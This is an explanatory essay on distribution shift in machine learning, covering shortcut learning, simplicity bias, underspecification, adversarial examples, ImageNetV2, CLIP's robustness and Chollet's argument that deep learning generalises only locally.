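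A network can learn shortcuts even when it is trained and tested within a single hospital. At Mount Sinai, a network could tell portable scans taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with 100% accuracy, and pneumonia was more common on the wards, so a scan's origin could help a network predict pneumonia. Some shortcuts work in every hospital. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, so a network can learn to detect the tube instead of the collapse. Testing at other hospitals will not expose this if they use tubes too, but the network would miss untreated patients, who are the ones who need a diagnosis.

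### Simplicity bias

The background in the cow photographs and the hospital in the X-rays improved predictions on the training distribution. Neural networks rely on shortcuts even when another feature would predict just as well or better, because gradient descent learns some features much more easily than others. Researchers call this tendency simplicity bias, and many credit it for the good performance of large networks on i.i.d. data.

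In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) measure a feature's simplicity by counting the straight pieces a decision boundary needs to get the best possible accuracy from that feature. The boundary needs one piece if one class lies above zero and the other below, and six if the two classes alternate in seven bands.

In one experiment, Shah and colleagues made images by placing an MNIST digit above a CIFAR10 photograph. A 0 always appeared with a car and a 1 with a truck, so either half was enough to determine the label. Four standard networks trained on 50,000 of these images all reached 100% accuracy. Randomising the photographs had almost no effect on the networks' outputs, while randomising the digits reduced performance to the level of guessing. The networks had learned to use the digit and ignore the photograph, although a network trained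 to tell the cars from the trucks without any digits got 95.4% right.

The digit was the more accurate clue, at 100% against 95.4%, but Shah and colleagues found that networks also rely on a simple feature when it is the less accurate one. They made an artificial dataset with one simple feature, which could predict the label 95% of the time, and several seven-band features, each of which could predict it every time. Networks trained on the seven-band features alone reached 100% test accuracy. When Shah and colleagues added the simple feature, accuracy on i.i.d. test data fell to about 95%, and randomising that feature brought it down to 50%. A wide search over training settings did not help.

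Shah and colleagues also prove that a network with one hidden layer behaves this way on a simplified dataset. In that dataset, a simple feature is −1 for one class and 1 for the other. A more complex feature is 0 for one class and either −1 or 1 for the other, so its average is zero in both classes. Early in training, changing the weight on the complex feature helps with some examples and hurts with about as many others, so that weight barely moves. Increasing the weight on the simple feature helps with every example, so that weight grows quickly. Once the network classifies the training examples correctly, there is almost no loss left to drive further learning. Geirhos and colleagues note that the usual loss function for classification likewise tends to make networks stop learning once they have found a simple predictor.

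Explaining failures on real data also requires assuming that spurious features tend to be simple, which Shah and colleagues offer as a hypothesis. It is plausible for grass, which a network can detect by colour, whereas a cow's shape changes with the viewpoint. In *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021) argue that the problem is worse for harder tasks, because these leave room for more spurious patterns that are simpler than the right answer. They joined images from four datasets so that each image predicted the label, and found that ordinary training used only the MNIST digit in every run.

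The evidence for extreme simplicity bias comes mostly from artificial images like these. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) attributes this reliance to the lack of a general, rigorous definition of a feature, and supplies one only for networks with one hidden layer. Nobody can split a natural photograph into a simple half and a complex half, so it is hard to tell how completely networks ignore complex features in ordinary use.

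### Underspecification

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) found in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that networks trained in the same way often fail in different ways, which simplicity bias alone does not explain. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many different models with equally good i.i.d. test scores. These models may behave very differently under shift, and their test scores give no basis for choosing between them.

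One of their examples is a standard model of an epidemic. Early on, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, where β is the number of people an infected person infects per day and D is the number of days that person stays infectious. If β is 0.2 and D is 10, infections grow by about 10% a day. They grow at the same rate if β is 0.6 and D is 2. Both versions fit early case counts equally well, but at the peak about 15% of the population is infectious in the first version and 1.5% in the second. Which version training returns depends on the values it starts from, which the modeller picks arbitrarily.

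To look for the same problem in image recognition, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard network of the time, on ImageNet. The copies differed only in their random seed, the number that fixes random choices such as the initial weights. The team tested all 50 on ordinary ImageNet photographs, corrupted versions of them, and ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in unusual positions and settings.

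| Test images | Average accuracy of 50 networks | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| Reduced contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 points |

The networks' scores varied more than twenty times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. A network's score on ordinary images was a poor predictor of its score on corrupted ones. Two networks gave different answers for 16% of ordinary photographs and 51% of ObjectNet photographs. A larger network, first trained on a much bigger collection of images, did better on every test, but its scores still varied more on corrupted images than on ordinary ones.

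However, the seed explains little of the drop. The average network fell 56 points on pixelated images, and a lucky seed would recover only a few of them. All 50 networks shared most of this weakness, as we would expect if simplicity bias led them to similar features. The seed seems mainly to affect which features a network learns when several are about equally easy to learn.

Smaller differences can still matter in medicine. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten networks to detect diabetic eye disease, again varying only the random starting point. The networks' performance varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test set. Two of the networks gave similarly reliable probabilities for images from the familiar cameras, but their reliability differed considerably for images from the new one. Testing only with the old cameras would not have shown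 a hospital which of the two networks would be more reliable with the new camera.

### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually too slightly for people to notice, so that a model gets it wrong. Geirhos and colleagues describe such inputs as worst-case OOD data. The i.i.d. guarantee does not cover them because an attacker searches for inputs that cause errors instead of drawing them at random from P, and can find such inputs even if they almost never occur under P.

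Researchers disagree about why adversarial examples exist. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, attribute them to "non-robust features", patterns that do predict the label but that a tiny change to the image can reverse. In one experiment, they altered images until a network misclassified them, then trained a new network on the altered images with the wrong labels. For example, they might add an imperceptible pattern to a photograph of a dog so that the first network classified it as a cat, then label it "cat". The new network, trained only on such images, did well on ordinary photographs, so it must have learned something from the patterns that was true of real cats. As *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) notes, this would also explain why an image that fools one network often fools others, since they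 learn the same features.

*A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) collected several replies. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) calculated that faint traces of robust features could account for at least 23.5 points of the new network's 88% accuracy. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) constructed adversarial examples that exploit flaws in one classifier and no real pattern in the data. These replies limit the claim without refuting it, because Goh's figure leaves most of the 88% unexplained and Nakkiran's result shows only that some adversarial examples have another cause. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) accepts that both kinds exist and distinguishes between them.

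Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, offer a newer proposal. They suggest that the main cause of adversarial examples may be superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. In very small models, changing the amount of superposition changed how easily the models could be fooled. For ResNet18, an ordinary image classifier, they report only an effect in the other direction, with training on adversarial examples reducing superposition. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) connects this finding to the older account by explaining that adversarial training makes a network drop its non-robust features, which leaves it fewer to store. On artificial data with known features, the network dropped exactly the non-robust ones.

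### Shortcuts in language models

Early language models used shortcuts, as image classifiers did. BERT, a model from 2018, learned to use the word "not", which was often enough to identify the right side of an argument. Its accuracy fell to chance when researchers removed such cues from the test. D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 versions of BERT to judge how similar two sentences are. All were about equally accurate, but they differed in how strongly they associated occupations with men or women. The correlation between a version's associations and the actual share of women in each occupation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, depending on the random seeds.

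Later models learn from much more varied text. Gui and Ji (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in LLMs via Causality-Aware Post-Training*, acknowledge that this should help. If every topic appears with enough different conclusions, the training data start to resemble a randomised experiment, and the topic no longer predicts the conclusion. But they argue that many spurious links survive. The answer to a reasoning problem depends on its logical structure, not its topic, yet some topics and conclusions often occur together in the training text. A model trained on many texts saying that smoking causes lung cancer may give that answer in a puzzle whose premises rule it out. Gui and Ji cite earlier studies in which changing only the names in a problem made language models reason less accurately.

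Their proposed remedy also tests this explanation. They used another model, GPT-4o-mini, to replace the events in each problem with random capital letters, so that "the alarm is set" might become "A". They then fine-tuned (trained further) models with about three billion weights on just 100 of the rewritten problems. These models did better than ordinarily fine-tuned models and some larger models on one benchmark of causal reasoning and one of logical deduction, both on familiar kinds of problem and under shift.

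This suggests that the original wording misled the models, but there are other possible explanations. Replacing events with letters makes unfamiliar problems look like the training problems, and GPT-4o-mini does part of the task by picking out the events. The models are also small by current standards, at three billion weights, so the result may not apply to the strongest models.

Evidence from 2026 on a larger model is also ambiguous. Lin and colleagues overestimated GPT-4.1's scores most on problems with altered logic. The model may have matched new problems to familiar ones by their wording, but the same overestimate would occur if it reasoned correctly and those problems were harder.

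## How much accuracy falls when the inputs change

Researchers measure the effect of distribution shift by testing a model again on the same task with inputs from a different source. The drops in accuracy they have found range from almost nothing to more than 40 percentage points. For many shifts the drop is also regular, which the bounds described earlier give no reason to expect.

### Rebuilding the ImageNet test set

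In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tried to make a second ImageNet test set with no shift from the original. They collected photographs from Flickr, a photo-sharing site that had supplied much of ImageNet, and kept those uploaded around the same time as the original images. Crowd workers then looked at grids of 48 candidates and selected those that showed a given object, following the instructions used for the original. The new test set, ImageNetV2, has ten photographs for each of the 1,000 classes.

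Every model they tested did worse on it.

| Model | Original test set | ImageNetV2 | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher vectors (an older method, not a neural network) | 35.1% | 24.1% | 11.0 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 |
| PNASNet (the best on the original set) | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |

With 10,000 images, chance accounts for about one point of the drop at most. Another possible cause was the reuse of the original test set, which researchers had been tuning their models against for almost ten years. If that had inflated the scores, later models, which had been tuned more, should have gained less on the new images than on the old ones, but they gained slightly more. Across all the models, accuracy on ImageNetV2 was close to 1.11 times the original accuracy minus 20.2 points, so each point gained on the old test set corresponded to a gain of about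 1.11 points on the new one. Recht and colleagues acknowledge that this does not rule out inflation that was the same for every model.

The remaining explanation is a difference between the two distributions, and the crowd workers' choices suggest its source. Recht and colleagues recorded each photograph's selection frequency, the share of workers who said that it showed the object. The original test photographs averaged 0.71. For ImageNetV2, the team matched the original frequencies class by class and got an average of 0.73. They also made two easier test sets from the same pool of candidates, one of photographs that at least 70% of workers had selected and one of the most frequently selected photographs. Compared with the original test set, average accuracy was 11.8 points lower on ImageNetV2, 3.2 points lower on the 70% set, and 2.1 points higher on the most frequently selected photographs.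 Accuracy therefore varied by about 14 points across three sets of correctly labelled photographs from the same website.

The matching was probably imperfect. With as few as ten workers per photograph, some unclear pictures will get a high frequency by luck, and an unfiltered pool is likely to contain more unclear pictures than ImageNet. ImageNetV2 may therefore be harder than its frequencies suggest. But it doesn't seem to be much harder for people. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) cite an experiment in which people were about equally accurate on both test sets.

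### Odd angles, new hospitals and new cameras

ObjectNet changes the inputs much more, by showing familiar objects in unusual positions and settings. According to *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection* (2022), crowd workers took the dataset's 50,000 photographs of 313 kinds of object, 113 of which are also ImageNet classes. On those 113 classes, the best networks of the time scored 40 to 45 points lower than on ImageNet.

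Borji objected in *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020) that this comparison was unfair, because many of the photographs show cluttered scenes and the networks had to name one object among several. *The Foes of Neural Network's Data Efficiency Among Unnecessary Input Dimensions* (2021) reports that classifying each object in isolation removed a large part of the drop, though Taori and colleagues note that a substantial drop remained. Because isolating an object removes both the other objects and the background, the result cannot show whether the networks had named another object in the photograph or relied on a misleading background, which would be a shortcut.

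Koh, Sagawa and colleagues assembled *WILDS* (2020), a collection of datasets in which the shift comes from an actual use of machine learning. In one of them, Camelyon17, the task is to detect tumours in images of tissue from breast cancer patients. The test images come from a hospital that supplied no training data and that stains and scans its tissue differently. In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller, Taori and colleagues found that models with 95% accuracy at the training hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% at the new one. In another dataset, iWildCam, the task is to name the species of animals photographed by automatic cameras, and the test photographs come from cameras with new angles, lighting and backgrounds.

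These figures are out of date because they describe models from 2021 or earlier, most of which were trained on one fairly narrow dataset. Many later image models were first trained on web collections hundreds of times the size of ImageNet. OpenAI's CLIP, an early example, lost only about 6 points on ImageNetV2, half the usual drop.

### Accuracy on the line

Miller and colleagues trained and tested more than 3,000 models. For each shift, they plotted each model's accuracy on the new distribution against its accuracy on the training distribution. For many shifts, the points lay almost exactly on a straight line. The table gives R², the share of the variation in accuracy on the new distribution that the line accounts for.

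| Training distribution | New distribution | R² |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR10 | A rebuilt CIFAR10 test set | 0.997 |
| CIFAR10 | CIFAR10 with artificial fog | 0.990 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Satellite images, 2016–2018 | 0.984 |
| iWildCam, networks first trained on ImageNet | New cameras | 0.881 |
| iWildCam, networks trained from scratch | New cameras | 0.536 |
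| CIFAR10 | CIFAR10 with random noise | 0.44 |

When accuracy on CIFAR10's rebuilt test set was plotted against accuracy on the original, deep networks fell on the same line as much older methods such as nearest-neighbour classifiers. Changing a model's settings, its training time or the number of i.i.d. training examples moved it only along this line. More data of the same kind therefore raised OOD accuracy, but only by as much as the rise in accuracy on the original test set would predict.

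This seems to contradict the example of the cows and camels, where a larger sample made training more likely to select the rule that failed elsewhere. A simple model by Miller and colleagues shows how both can happen. Suppose that there are two classes, and that the inputs in each are spread evenly in all directions around a centre, at μ for one class and −μ for the other, with standard deviation σ. A linear classifier with a weight vector θ of length 1 then has accuracy Φ(θ·μ/σ), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The shift multiplies μ by α and σ by γ, and also moves the centres a distance β in a random direction Δ. Substituting the new centre and spread into the formula for accuracy gives

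$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{new}})=\frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{old}})+\frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\,\theta\cdot\Delta.$$

In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any θ fixed beforehand, so the last term nearly vanishes. The remaining terms give a straight line when both axes are scaled by Φ⁻¹, which stretches them near 0% and 100%. Miller and colleagues scaled their plots in the same way. If α/γ is 0.7, a classifier with 97.7% accuracy falls to 91.9%, and one with 84.1% falls to 75.8%. The shift makes the classes harder to tell apart and lowers every classifier's accuracy according to the same rule.

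The cow example breaks the condition that the shift be unrelated to what the classifiers have learned, because the new collection reverses the clue that the best classifier uses. Miller and colleagues note that the line can also disappear when an adversary who knows the classifiers chooses Δ. In their model, it also disappears if the shift changes the shape of the spread. They checked this prediction on CIFAR10 by replacing plain random noise with noise whose pattern of variation matched that of the images, and R² rose from 0.44 to 0.93.

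On Camelyon17, models' accuracies on familiar and shifted data do not fall on a precise line, even when each model's results are averaged over ten training runs. Data augmentation, which artificially varies the training images, reduced the scatter but did not eliminate it. Higher accuracy on familiar data can even go with lower accuracy on shifted data, as may have happened with the pneumonia networks that learned to recognise the hospital.

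Fitting a line that relates accuracy on the original distribution to accuracy on the new one requires labelled examples from the new distribution. Nothing in the training data shows whether a future shift will preserve a strong linear relationship, as ImageNetV2 does, or only a weak one, as Camelyon17 does. The impossibility results for unlabelled target data therefore still apply.

### Effective robustness

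Where there is a line, a higher score on the new test set does not show that a model copes better with the shift. Taori and colleagues give the example of one model that falls from 80% to 75% and another that falls from 90% to 76%. The second is more accurate on the new data, but it lost 14 points and the first lost only 5. They therefore define effective robustness as the distance above the line,

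$$\rho(f)=\text{acc}_{\text{new}}(f)-\beta\big(\text{acc}_{\text{old}}(f)\big),$$

where β(x) is now the accuracy on the new test set that the line predicts for a standard model with accuracy x on the old one. On the ImageNetV2 line, a model with 75% on the original test set should get about 63%. If it gets 69%, its effective robustness is 6 points.

Taori and colleagues evaluated 204 ImageNet models, many of them designed to withstand noise, blur or adversarial changes. That resistance seldom carried over to natural shifts, which are differences between sets of unaltered photographs. Only training on larger and more varied data helped with several natural shifts, and the gains were small. Among the more accurate models, the notable exceptions scored 1.1 to 2.1 percentage points above the accuracy expected from their ImageNet scores. The quantity of data alone did not ensure a gain, since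 of two models trained on the same 300 million Google images, one scored 1.1 points above the expected accuracy and the other 0.23 points below it.

Miller and colleagues also found mixed results for networks trained first on ImageNet and then on another task. On iWildCam, these networks followed a different line from networks trained from scratch. On satellite images, they were more accurate but stayed on the same line as networks trained from scratch. One conjecture is that ImageNet's varied viewpoints prepare a network for cameras at new angles but help little with satellite images, which all show the ground from above. If so, additional data raise effective robustness when they contain the kind of variation that the shift introduces.

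### CLIP

CLIP was the first large departure from the line. OpenAI trained it on 400 million images from the web with their accompanying text. It learned to match each image with its own text, so it can classify a photograph by comparing it with phrases such as "a photo of a dog", without training on ImageNet's labels. Its accuracy on ImageNetV2, ObjectNet, drawings and several other test sets was higher than the line predicted.

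CLIP differed from earlier classifiers in many ways, so Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested five possible causes of its robustness in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*. Earlier work had already ruled out the size of the training set, which only moves a model along the line relating accuracy on the original test set to accuracy on the shifted one.

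To test the role of language, they found the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet photographs. They trained one model on the photographs and this text, using CLIP's method, and another on the same photographs with ordinary class labels. Both models lay close to the same line, far below CLIP. Giving the first model CLIP's trained text component improved its accuracy but not its effective robustness.

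The next experiment removed most of the language but kept a varied set of images. CLIP-style training on YFCC-15M, a collection of about 15 million captioned Flickr photographs, produces effective robustness. Fang and colleagues took a network trained on these images without captions, then taught it ImageNet's classes using the 1.7 million photographs whose text contained the name of exactly one class.

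| Training on YFCC-15M | ImageNet | Average over shifted test sets |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, with full captions | 37.9% | 19.9% |
| Images alone, then class names | 35.7% | 18.8% |

The two models had similar effective robustness. The remaining possible explanations for CLIP's robustness were the phrases used at test time and its loss function, which pulls matching pairs together and pushes others apart. Changing the phrases raised effective robustness only by lowering accuracy, much as mixing in random guesses would. Similar loss functions gave little or no benefit when used to train on ImageNet alone. Fang and colleagues conclude that CLIP's robustness comes almost entirely from its training distribution.

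Their argument by elimination is persuasive, but the models in these experiments were much weaker than CLIP. The best one trained on the Flickr text scored 31.5% on ImageNet. *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) notes that the experiments covered only low accuracies, and treats the source of CLIP's robustness as an open question. Captions might matter more in a larger model. Fang and colleagues also do not identify which property of the varied images helps. Training on many kinds of photograph might teach a network features that work anywhere, or the training set might contain images like those in the tests.

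### Whether the drawings were new to CLIP

A test set of sketches and paintings is out-of-distribution for a network trained on ImageNet, which consists almost entirely of photographs, but it may not be for a network trained on images from the web. An earlier study removed from a web dataset the images that closely resembled test images, and found that CLIP still did well. However, millions of other sketches remained in the dataset.

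Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, set out to remove the whole style. They started with LAION-200M, which contains about 200 million web images with near-duplicates removed. Annotators labelled 19,000 of these as natural, as renditions (such as sketches, paintings and graphics) or as ambiguous, mainly by whether the picture preserved fine texture. The team trained classifiers on most of these labels and set the thresholds so that 98% of the validation images assigned to a style belonged to it. The classifiers then picked out 57 million natural images and 16 million renditions from the full collection, and the team set aside the rest.

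By the same strict standard, at least 7.9% of LAION-200M consists of renditions, compared with 0.4% of ImageNet. LAION-200M has about 3,000 times as many renditions in total. Without the near-copies, the dataset from the earlier study still contained about 12 million renditions.

The team then trained CLIP on the natural images alone and tested it on renditions, after removing any natural images from the test sets. It did markedly worse than CLIP trained on the mixed collection. Mayilvahanan and colleagues conclude that examples from the test domain in the training data explain a large part of CLIP's success, and that web-scale training creates only an "illusion" of OOD generalisation. "Illusion" is a little too strong, because they also find that training on one style gives some ability with the other. However, some of that ability may come from images that their imperfect filter missed.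 If 2% of the natural set is misclassified, more than a million of its images are not clearly photographs.

This result fits well with that of Fang and colleagues. A distribution of photographs doesn't include sketches, but the web contains millions of them. Wider data helped CLIP at least partly by making an out-of-distribution test close to in-distribution. That is a real improvement for anyone who wants to classify sketches, but it makes CLIP's score on them poor evidence of how it would do on a style missing from the web.

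Wide data can even help a model that has only narrow data. In *What LLMs Know but Don't Say*, Rezaeimanesh, Thind and colleagues (2026) took 15 datasets, mostly public ones on subjects such as credit and heart failure, and removed certain groups from the training records, much like the earlier case of the hospital that had never treated anyone over 50. They measured how strongly a language model favoured the word "positive" over "negative" in sentences about each variable's effect on the outcome, and used the results as starting assumptions for a simple statistical model. On average, this recovered 42% of the performance lost by leaving the groups out, using information from the language model's training text.

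### Language models

What counts as new is harder to define for a language model. These models first train on a huge body of text, which developers often do not disclose, and then train further on smaller datasets. The same input can be familiar from one stage and new to another, as Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models*. For example, a programming request in an unusual format may resemble much of the original text but none of the later examples of how to follow instructions.

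Researchers often judge a language model's robustness by one out-of-distribution (OOD) test set. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) asked whether success on one such set predicts success on others. They fine-tuned models from two open families, OPT and OLMo2, to decide whether one sentence follows from another. Each model was trained on at most 128 examples from one dataset and tested on seven others. The table shows some results for the largest models after training on the SNLI dataset. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

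| Test set | OPT, 30 billion weights | OLMo2, 32 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI (in-distribution) | 96.1% | 98.0% |
| MNLI | 86.0% | 84.1% |
| SciTail | 76.8% | 60.7% |
| HANS | 58.8% | 66.7% |
| PAWS | 49.7% | 69.6% |

A researcher who tested only on SciTail would call OPT the more robust model, and one who tested only on PAWS would choose OLMo2.

Boglioni and colleagues then applied much the same idea as effective robustness. They tested each model repeatedly during fine-tuning, fitted a curve that predicted its OOD accuracy from its in-distribution accuracy, and measured its deviations from the curve on each test set. A model that was above its curve on one test set showed no general tendency to be above it on the others, as would be expected if models had a general ability to handle shift. The deviations on some pairs of test sets rose and fell together, while those on other pairs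 moved in opposite directions, and the same pair could do either, depending on the model.

This result is a good reason not to rely on one OOD test, but only weak evidence that no general ability exists. The study covers one task and three training runs per model. The deviations may be largely noise, which would also make their signs inconsistent. The models are old or modest by current standards, and checks on whether the test sets were in their training data were mostly inconclusive.

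Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, studied the shift that affects every public chatbot as its users change. They took English prompts from WildChat, a collection of a million conversations with OpenAI's models between April 2023 and May 2024, and sorted the prompts by month, type of user and location. They then fine-tuned three open models, with 7 to 14 billion weights, on prompts from one group and the answers that OpenAI's models had given. GPT-4o judged each resulting model's answers to prompts from a second group against those of a copy trained on that second group's prompts.

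| What differed | Similarity of prompts (0 to 1) | Lost | Won | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.54 | 44% | 37% | 16% |
| Type of user | 0.61 | 87% | 2% | 9% |
| Location | 0.05 | 88% | 1% | 9% |

Two random samples of prompts have a similarity of 0.96 on this scale. The average loss rate over the three kinds of shift is 73%, which Seegmiller and Preum describe as a large drop in performance. The loss rate measures how often a model loses a comparison, not how much its accuracy falls, so a model whose answers were always slightly worse would lose every comparison.

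The size of the shift does not explain the losses well. Prompts from different types of user were slightly more similar than prompts from different months, but the loss rate across user types was twice as high. One likely reason is that in the comparisons over time, the competing model's training period included all of the other model's, so the two were trained on much the same prompts. Where their training sets overlapped most, the model with the older prompts lost only slightly more often than it won. Another possible reason is that heavy users often sent the same template repeatedly, so a model trained on their prompts may have had near-copies of the test prompts in its training data, as CLIP had near-copies of the test images.

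## Chollet's argument that deep learning generalises only locally

Much of CLIP's success with sketches came from the millions of sketches in its training data. François Chollet, who created the neural network library Keras, had argued years earlier that deep learning in general succeeds only close to its training data. He set out the argument in May 2017 in *The limitations of deep learning*, a post on the Keras blog. He gave it formal definitions in 2019 and still defends a version of it in his textbook.

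### The argument of 2017

A neural network takes in each image or sentence as a list of numbers, which one can picture as a point in a space with many dimensions. Each layer of the network moves the points. Chollet compares this to uncrumpling a ball of paper, where the crumpled paper is the data and each layer makes one of the movements that uncrumple it.

Chollet's first premise is that the whole network is a continuous map, so a small enough change in the input changes the output only slightly. Gradient descent requires this because it calculates how small adjustments to the weights would change the loss.

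The next premise is that learning such a map requires a dense sampling of inputs and their correct outputs. Training fits the map to these examples. A smooth map will probably be about right between two neighbouring examples, but almost nothing constrains it far from any example.

Chollet adds that most programs cannot be learned in this way. For most tasks, he says, either no network of practical size could perform the task, or one exists but training cannot find it because the transformation is too complex or the right data do not exist. He called even sorting a list "tremendously difficult" for a network to learn. He concludes that a network's answers quickly stop making sense when inputs differ even slightly from the training data, and that adding layers and data only superficially reduces the problem.

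Chollet's "even slightly" is too strong, because the better networks still classified most photographs in the rebuilt ImageNet test set correctly. His claim holds better for larger changes, such as a different hospital's way of staining tissue, though some networks did well even there.

### The moon rocket

Chollet's main example is landing a rocket on the moon. A network that learned the launch settings by trial and error would need thousands or even millions of launches. People worked out the physics instead, which he says lets them succeed in one or a few attempts.

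The physics is what he calls an abstract model, and throwing a ball shows what such a model contributes. On level ground without air, a ball thrown at speed v and angle θ lands at a distance of

$$R=\frac{v^2\sin 2\theta}{g},$$

where g is the strength of gravity. Someone who knows this formula needs only one throw on the moon. If a ball thrown at 10 metres per second and 45 degrees lands 62 metres away, g is about 1.6, and the formula then gives the result of every other throw. At 20 metres per second, the ball will go four times as far. A network trained on throws made on Earth, where the first ball would land after about 10 metres, has no reason to give either answer. The formula reduces everything unknown about the moon to one number, and it holds at speeds that nobody has tried.

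The comparison is not quite fair, because the engineers start with centuries of physics that the network lacks. Training the network in a simulator would not make it fair either, because whoever wrote the simulator would have supplied the physics. A fair comparison must account for each side's prior knowledge, which Chollet tries to do in his later work.

### Degrees of generalisation

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) informally defines generalisation as the ability to handle situations or tasks that differ from those encountered before, and he distinguishes several degrees of it.

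| Degree | What the system can handle | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only cases that involve no uncertainty | A noughts-and-crosses program that checks every possible game |
| Local, or "robustness" | New points from a known distribution, for one task or a well-defined set of known tasks, given a sufficiently dense sampling of examples | Telling cats from dogs in new photographs, after training on many labelled ones |
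| Broad, or "flexibility" | A broad category of tasks and environments without further human intervention, including situations its creators could not have foreseen | A robot that can make coffee in a kitchen it has never entered |
| Extreme | Entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier situations, in any domain within a wide scope | People, and possibly other intelligent species |

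Local generalisation is close to what the i.i.d. guarantee covers, but it also requires the examples to be dense. In 2019, Chollet thought that even the most advanced AI systems had arguably not reached broad generalisation.

Chollet also distinguishes two kinds of generalisation. System-centric generalisation is the ability to handle situations that are new to the system. Developer-aware generalisation is the ability to handle situations that are new to both the system and its developer. If a programmer studies a chess opening and writes the right replies into a program, the program can handle that opening even though it has never played it. This counts as system-centric but not developer-aware generalisation, because the programmer had already solved the problem.

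These definitions are hard to apply to a chatbot trained on most of the web, because they do not settle what counts as one task. Someone might ask the chatbot for a sonnet that explains mortgage rules. If its task is to continue text, and the known distribution is everything people write online, the request is a point from that distribution and writing the sonnet is local generalisation. If poetry, law and programming are separate tasks, the chatbot handles a broad category of tasks without further human help, including requests its developers could not have foreseen, which meets the definition of broad generalisation.

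It is also almost impossible to establish whether the request is new to the system, because the developers have not read most of the training text and cannot say whether it contains something similar. They can easily tell whether the request is new to them, but that shows little. The second reading describes well what the chatbot can do for its users, but crediting this to an ability to handle novelty would be premature without testing the chatbot on tasks known to be missing from its training data.

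### How data can "buy" skill

In 2019 Chollet complained more broadly that AI researchers measured skill at particular tasks, which is a poor measure of generalisation because developers can produce skill with enough data or built-in knowledge. His example is a program that stores every training situation in a table with the right response and, for a new situation, looks up the most similar one. Given unlimited training data, this program could master any video game.

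Suppose each situation is a number between 0 and 1, and a lookup table stores examples whose answers work for any situation within 0.05 of them. Ten evenly spaced examples then cover every situation. If two numbers describe each situation, full coverage takes 100 examples, and with ten numbers it takes ten billion. Adding examples makes the table more skilled, raising its score from almost nothing to perfect, but it generalises no better because each example still covers only situations within 0.05 of it.

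Chollet considers the deep learning models of the time similar to this table. He cites OpenAI Five, a system that beat top players of the video game Dota 2 after the equivalent of 45,000 years of play. Within days of OpenAI letting the public play against it, people who were not champions had found reliable ways to beat it. He also cites a finding that 30 million training situations were not enough for a network to learn to drive by imitation.

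The analogy is weak in one respect, because a network learns its own measure of similarity, whereas the table's is fixed. A network trained on varied images may come to treat a photograph and a sketch of a dog as similar, and each training example would then help it with a wider range of inputs. In 2019 Chollet accepted that methods derived from deep learning might generalise more strongly, but he thought that beating people at games with unlimited training data could never show this.

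### Intelligence as efficiency

He proposes measuring intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, which is how well a system turns what it knows and experiences into skill at new tasks. In outline, each task contributes

$$\frac{\text{skill}\times\text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{priors}+\text{experience}},$$

and the total is an average over a chosen range of tasks, weighted by how much each one matters. Priors are the relevant information that the system has before training on the task. Experience is the relevant information, new to the system, that it receives during training. If two systems reach the same skill on equally difficult tasks and one needs four times as much information in total, it gets a quarter of the credit.

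To define these quantities, Chollet uses algorithmic complexity. H(a) is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a, and H(a|b) is the length of the shortest program that produces a when given b. For a task T, let S be the shortest program that reaches the required skill in the final evaluation, and let S_train be the shortest program that does as well as possible on the training situations. Generalisation difficulty is then

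$$GD=\frac{H(S\mid S_{\text{train}})}{H(S)}.$$

If S is 1,000 bits long and turning S_train into S takes 200 bits of instructions, the generalisation difficulty (GD) is 0.2. If S_train already reaches the required skill, GD is zero. Chollet at one point describes GD as the fraction of the solution that the training solution explains, but his formula gives the fraction left unexplained, which matches the rest of his discussion. In a developer-aware version, the program that produces S also receives the system's initial state as input, so anything the developers built in lowers GD.

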